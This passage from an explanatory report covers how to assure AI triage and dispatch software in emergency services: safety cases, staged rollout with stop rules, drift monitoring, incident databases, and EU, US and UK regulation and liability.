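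The claim also sets a load limit of 60 calls an hour, but the paper drill reached only 45. If the software failed at 55 calls an hour, the room might fall behind. The limit also means staff must switch to a slower method when the 61st call in an hour comes in, at the busiest moment of the day. The service should either lower the limit to 45 or show in a drill that the paper method can handle more than 60.

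### Evidence about the part that learned from data

The best-known method for building such an argument for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For the ranking software, they would look roughly like this:

1. **Scope.** Describe the software's task, its surroundings and the safety requirements that follow from the hazard analysis.
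2. **Requirements.** Turn "no emergency waits behind a minor case" into something measurable, such as a minimum share of emergencies ranked at the top, including calls with background noise or an interpreter.
3. **Data.** Show that the calls used for training and testing are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The small number of interpreted calls would come to light here.
4. **Training.** Record how the developers built the model and why they chose this one.
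5. **Verification.** Test the finished model on calls that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** Check that it works with the control room's real phones, maps and staff, and that someone will notice when conditions go beyond its scope.

The method covers only the learned component. York's later guidance, SACE, has eight stages that cover the whole system in its environment, according to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. An ambulance service needs both, because a good ranking is useless if the radio network cannot get the order to a crew.

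A service that rents a general language model will usually struggle with the data and training stages, because the big providers disclose little about how they trained their models. The service has to rely more on its own verification and on close monitoring, and it should acknowledge this in its safety case.

### The standards of the English health service

In England, two standards already require much of this work. DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software and DCB0160 to organizations that use it. Makers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The documents include a hazard log and a safety case report. The organization that uses the software must assess the risks again for its own setting. An ambulance service cannot simply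 adopt the maker's safety case, because the maker knows the software but not the control room's layout, callers or fallback arrangements.

The review document explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which leaves them some room to depart from the standards for good reason. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* nevertheless tells developers that compliance is legally required. Parliament has since strengthened the duty to "must comply" and made it possible to bind software suppliers too. These powers will probably matter only once NHS England issues revised standards. Its consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026.

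The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Khozam (2025) argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that they assume software behaves consistently, testing reveals all the risks, and use matches the tests. In her view, AI breaks all three assumptions. NHS England's 11 focus groups largely agreed that the standards have gaps on AI and on monitoring after launch, and they considered the checks on compliance too weak. But they all wanted to keep the standards mandatory and knew of no suitable replacement. A hospital can run each test case several times and record the exact model version without waiting for the revision.

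### One-sided arguments and independent review

Critics object that a safety case encourages its writers to argue for a conclusion they already want. They usually work for the seller or the project team, so they look for evidence that the system is safe and may stop once they have enough.

In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades. They missed a serious fire hazard that a careful analysis should have found.

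Defenders reply that independent review is the remedy. For products it assesses centrally, NHS England issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" only after its Clinical Safety Group has reviewed and signed off the risk management plan, hazard log and safety case report, according to its *Clinical Safety*. Reviewers can find a weak argument in these documents but cannot easily find a failed test that was left out.

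Independent review works best when reviewers receive the raw results, including those of failed and abandoned tests, and can run their own test cases. They need the power to refuse approval, and their pay must not depend on granting it. They should also write down the strongest remaining reasons to doubt that the system is safe, so that whoever decides reads those alongside the safety case. A safety case is one-sided, but without one the decision would probably rest on a sales presentation, which is just as one-sided and gives reviewers less to challenge.

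### Releasing the system in stages

Even a sound safety case depends partly on predictions about how staff and callers will behave. A service can test those predictions by increasing the system's influence gradually. The figures in this plan for the ranking software are again placeholders.

| Stage | What happens | Pass mark | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software ranks real calls, but dispatchers do not see the results | At most 3 of 600 emergencies ranked too low | It slows the dispatch system |
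| Supervised use | Dispatchers see the ranking, and a clinician checks every decision before it takes effect | Over 600 emergencies, dispatchers' choices are no worse than before | The clinician prevents a mistake that could have killed someone |
| Limited use | One team uses it outside the busiest hours, and a clinician checks a sample | At most 5 of 400 emergencies ranked too low | A sixth miss, or one case of serious harm |
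| Wider use | All teams use it, up to the load limit | The service renews the safety case every year | The same limits, or an unannounced update |

The service has to set these numbers before the first stage. After a year of work and a signed contract, the project team will be tempted to accept four misses even if it would originally have set the limit at three.

Silent running measures errors on real callers at almost no risk, but it cannot show how staff will respond to the software. In Copenhagen, cardiac arrest software working alone did better than dispatchers, but showing them its alerts brought no clear improvement. The supervised stage therefore tests the dispatchers' choices rather than the software's.

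The stop rule for limited use halts the software at the sixth missed emergency. If the software still misses 0.5 percent of emergencies, it will miss about 2 of 400 on average, and chance alone will trigger the rule only about 2 percent of the time. If the miss rate has risen to 2 percent, the average is eight misses, and the rule will stop the software about 81 percent of the time. Stopping at the fourth miss would raise this to about 96 percent but would also stop a good program about 14 percent of the time. Since an unnecessary stop only returns the room to its old method, a cautious service might prefer to stop at four.

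The table does not include a named person to whom problems go. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as essential and would widen a system's autonomy only when every safety measure has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and such a person. The paper is a conceptual design and does not test whether this prevents harm, but a stop rule without a named person is easy to ignore.

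### Supervised use in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues' study of AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, ran from April to November 2025 and is a good example of the supervised stage. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused as planned to read all the transcripts and check that the supervision worked, then continued without changes. Seven physicians, trained in when to stop a chat, shared the supervision.

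Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's rules, and five because the system failed. A failure rate of 5 in 114 would be a serious hazard in an emergency service. The other two had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. They passed screening because the clinic had recorded a different reason for their visit. A safety case that excludes some patients therefore needs evidence that staff can recognize those patients in time.

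The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected the date of an operation. The first two remarks concerned emergencies, although the clinic had already screened out emergency cases. Such remarks are useful early warnings because they occur more often than stops.

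AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 55 of 98 patients (56 percent). Physicians who did not know the source of each treatment plan found AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's own doctors and nurse practitioners, but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic's staff could not always serve as a second check. In 16 of 60 surveys, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment.

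After 50 chats, responses had become slow, so the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. The study therefore tested each model on only about 50 patients, and no stops in 50 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of about 6 percent. Under a staged plan, a new model would have to repeat at least the earlier tests.

The result justifies trying lighter supervision with similar patients. It provides little evidence about emergency callers. Having a physician supervise every conversation would be too expensive for routine use.

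### Watching for drift and near misses

After launch, a system can become less accurate even if nothing breaks, which engineers call drift. This may happen because the callers change, for example when a new infection spreads, or because the provider updates the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommends at least three layers of oversight. In a control room, the dispatcher would correct individual rankings as they appear, a technical team would look for patterns over days and weeks, and a safety officer would check that both follow the law and the contract.

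The technical team can start by counting the calls that the software puts in the top group each day. If it usually puts 80 of 1,000 daily calls there, chance alone will rarely take the count below about 54 or above about 106. Weekends and holidays add variation, so the team should compare each day with similar days in the past. If a count falls outside the range, someone should listen to some of the calls, because the software may have become worse or something like a heat wave may have made more people ill.

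Reviewing a random sample of low-ranked calls is a weak check. In the opening example of a thousand callers, 1 of the 892 calls rated "not urgent" was an emergency. A reviewer who listened to 100 such calls a week would find one miss about every nine weeks. A better check is to review calls with some sign of trouble, such as those where the patient rang again, the crew asked for help on arrival or the hospital admitted the patient to intensive care.

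Staff should also report near misses, mistakes that could have harmed someone but did not. If a dispatcher moves a breathless man from ninth place to first, the record should show the software's ranking, the dispatcher's correction and the reason. Near misses show a problem before anyone dies of it, but only if staff can report them quickly and without fear of blame. Reports may fall because the software has improved or because staff have stopped writing them.

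On every shift, one named person must have the authority to switch the software off without asking a manager. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The named person therefore needs to know the conditions for switching the software off, see the relevant numbers and have practiced the procedure. Someone else, preferably with no stake in the project's success, should decide when to turn it back on.

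### What incident databases can show

Regulators collect reports of harm from medical devices. The best-known public collection is MAUDE, run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and doctors and patients may also send reports. A hospital can learn from these reports how a product has failed elsewhere and turn those failures into test cases.

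Such a database cannot show how often a product fails, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how often people used the product. In an invented example, program A has 40 reports from 2 million uses and program B has 5 reports from 50,000 uses. A looks eight times as dangerous by number of reports, but B looks five times as dangerous per use. If A's users report one in ten harmful errors and B's users report half, both programs cause 200 harmful errors per million uses.

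A report also does not prove that the device caused the harm. For triage software, missing reports are probably the bigger problem. When a program ranks a patient too low, there is no visible malfunction, and the family may blame the illness or a shortage of ambulances. Dispatch software that does not legally count as a medical device may never appear in the database, so finding no reports is not evidence that the software is safe.

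### European law

The European Union's AI Act classes software that ranks emergency calls, sends responders or triages emergency patients as high-risk. The duties for this category were to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Sellers will then have to manage risks, keep records and design the software so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what falls into the category:

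| Software | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency | Yes |
| Listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening emergency | Yes, although it only assists the call-taker |
| Orders patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | Yes |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Manages the network that carries emergency calls | No |
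| Monitors earthquakes or floods without deciding where to send responders | No |

Copenhagen's software would clearly belong in the second row. The last two rows show that "high-risk" is a legal category, not a measure of danger. Software like that behind the Optus outage or Google's missed earthquake alerts would probably not count as high-risk.

Triage software that diagnoses or assesses patients may count as a medical device. If it does, the EU's medical device rules already cover it, and it is usually also high-risk under another part of the Act, whose duties apply from August 2, 2028. A pending revision of the device rules could make them the primary framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

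Software already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private ambulance company that installs a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, which makes a safety case for that system more important.

### American and British rules

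In the United States, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device in 2016. To be excluded, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the reasons for its advice, and it must not analyze medical images or signals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29, as Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) shows.

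The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that gives a health professional a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that this leniency does not cover software that predicts a time-critical event. This limit is reasonable because a nurse with seconds to act cannot check the software's reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

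Rules for chatbots are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and took comments until October 19. The agency would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It is also considering competence tests modeled on how hospitals assess and credential doctors. The agency recognizes that software can do harm by sending too few or too many people to urgent care.

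Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That may be reasonable for a drafting tool, but it is risky for emergency triage because missed emergencies are so hard to find once a system is in use.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Until new rules take effect, AI devices fall under the general device regulations and, in England, the two NHS standards.

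### Who has to approve dispatch software

In most places, no outside body has to approve dispatch software before it goes live. In the US, the FDA has a role only if the software counts as a medical device, which a program that only records calls and tracks vehicles does not. Otherwise, cities and counties decide for themselves whether to use it. In the EU, sellers of call-ranking software will check their own compliance even after December 2027, because the AI Act reserves outside assessment mostly for medical devices, other regulated products and biometric systems. In England, an ambulance service's own clinical safety officer reviews the safety case. The clinical safety standards do not cover police and fire control rooms.

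A city or ambulance service that wants an independent review will usually have to arrange and pay for it. It can most easily write the review into the contract before buying, along with access to test results, notice of updates and the right to switch the software off without a penalty.

### Who is liable when staff follow or override it

Suppose a dispatcher accepts a ranking that puts a woman with a heart attack in sixth place, and she dies. Her family would normally sue the ambulance service, which is liable for its employees' mistakes. The service might then try to recover money from the system's seller. If the dispatcher had overruled a correct ranking, the family would still sue the service, but the service would have a much weaker claim against the seller.

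Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility for a machine's failure depends on whether someone could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. A hazard log can therefore help either side in court, because it may show that the service took care, or that it knew the software misjudged callers with interpreters and used it for them anyway. Reed and colleagues add that developers, companies that adapt a model and users each know different things about its risks. They would leave the main responsibility with the organization that uses the AI but have the law recognize what the others contributed.

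Existing court decisions do not settle who is liable when dispatch software contributes to harm. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal held the London Ambulance Service liable for an unjustified delay in reaching a woman with asthma after it had accepted the call. But the court distinguished that case from disputes over how a service divides scarce ambulances among patients, which ranking software helps to do. In the United States, many states protect 911 centers from ordinary negligence claims. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt rules that let people harmed by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. Claimants would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult if a dispatcher made the final choice.

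This uncertainty can affect decisions in the control room. If staff must justify every override in writing but can accept a ranking with one click, following the software will feel safer even when they doubt it. A service should therefore tell staff that it will judge overriding and accepting alike by what they could reasonably have known at the time. The software should automatically store what it recommended, what was on the screen and how long the dispatcher had to decide. A court could then use those records to judge whether the dispatcher had a real chance to notice a mistake.
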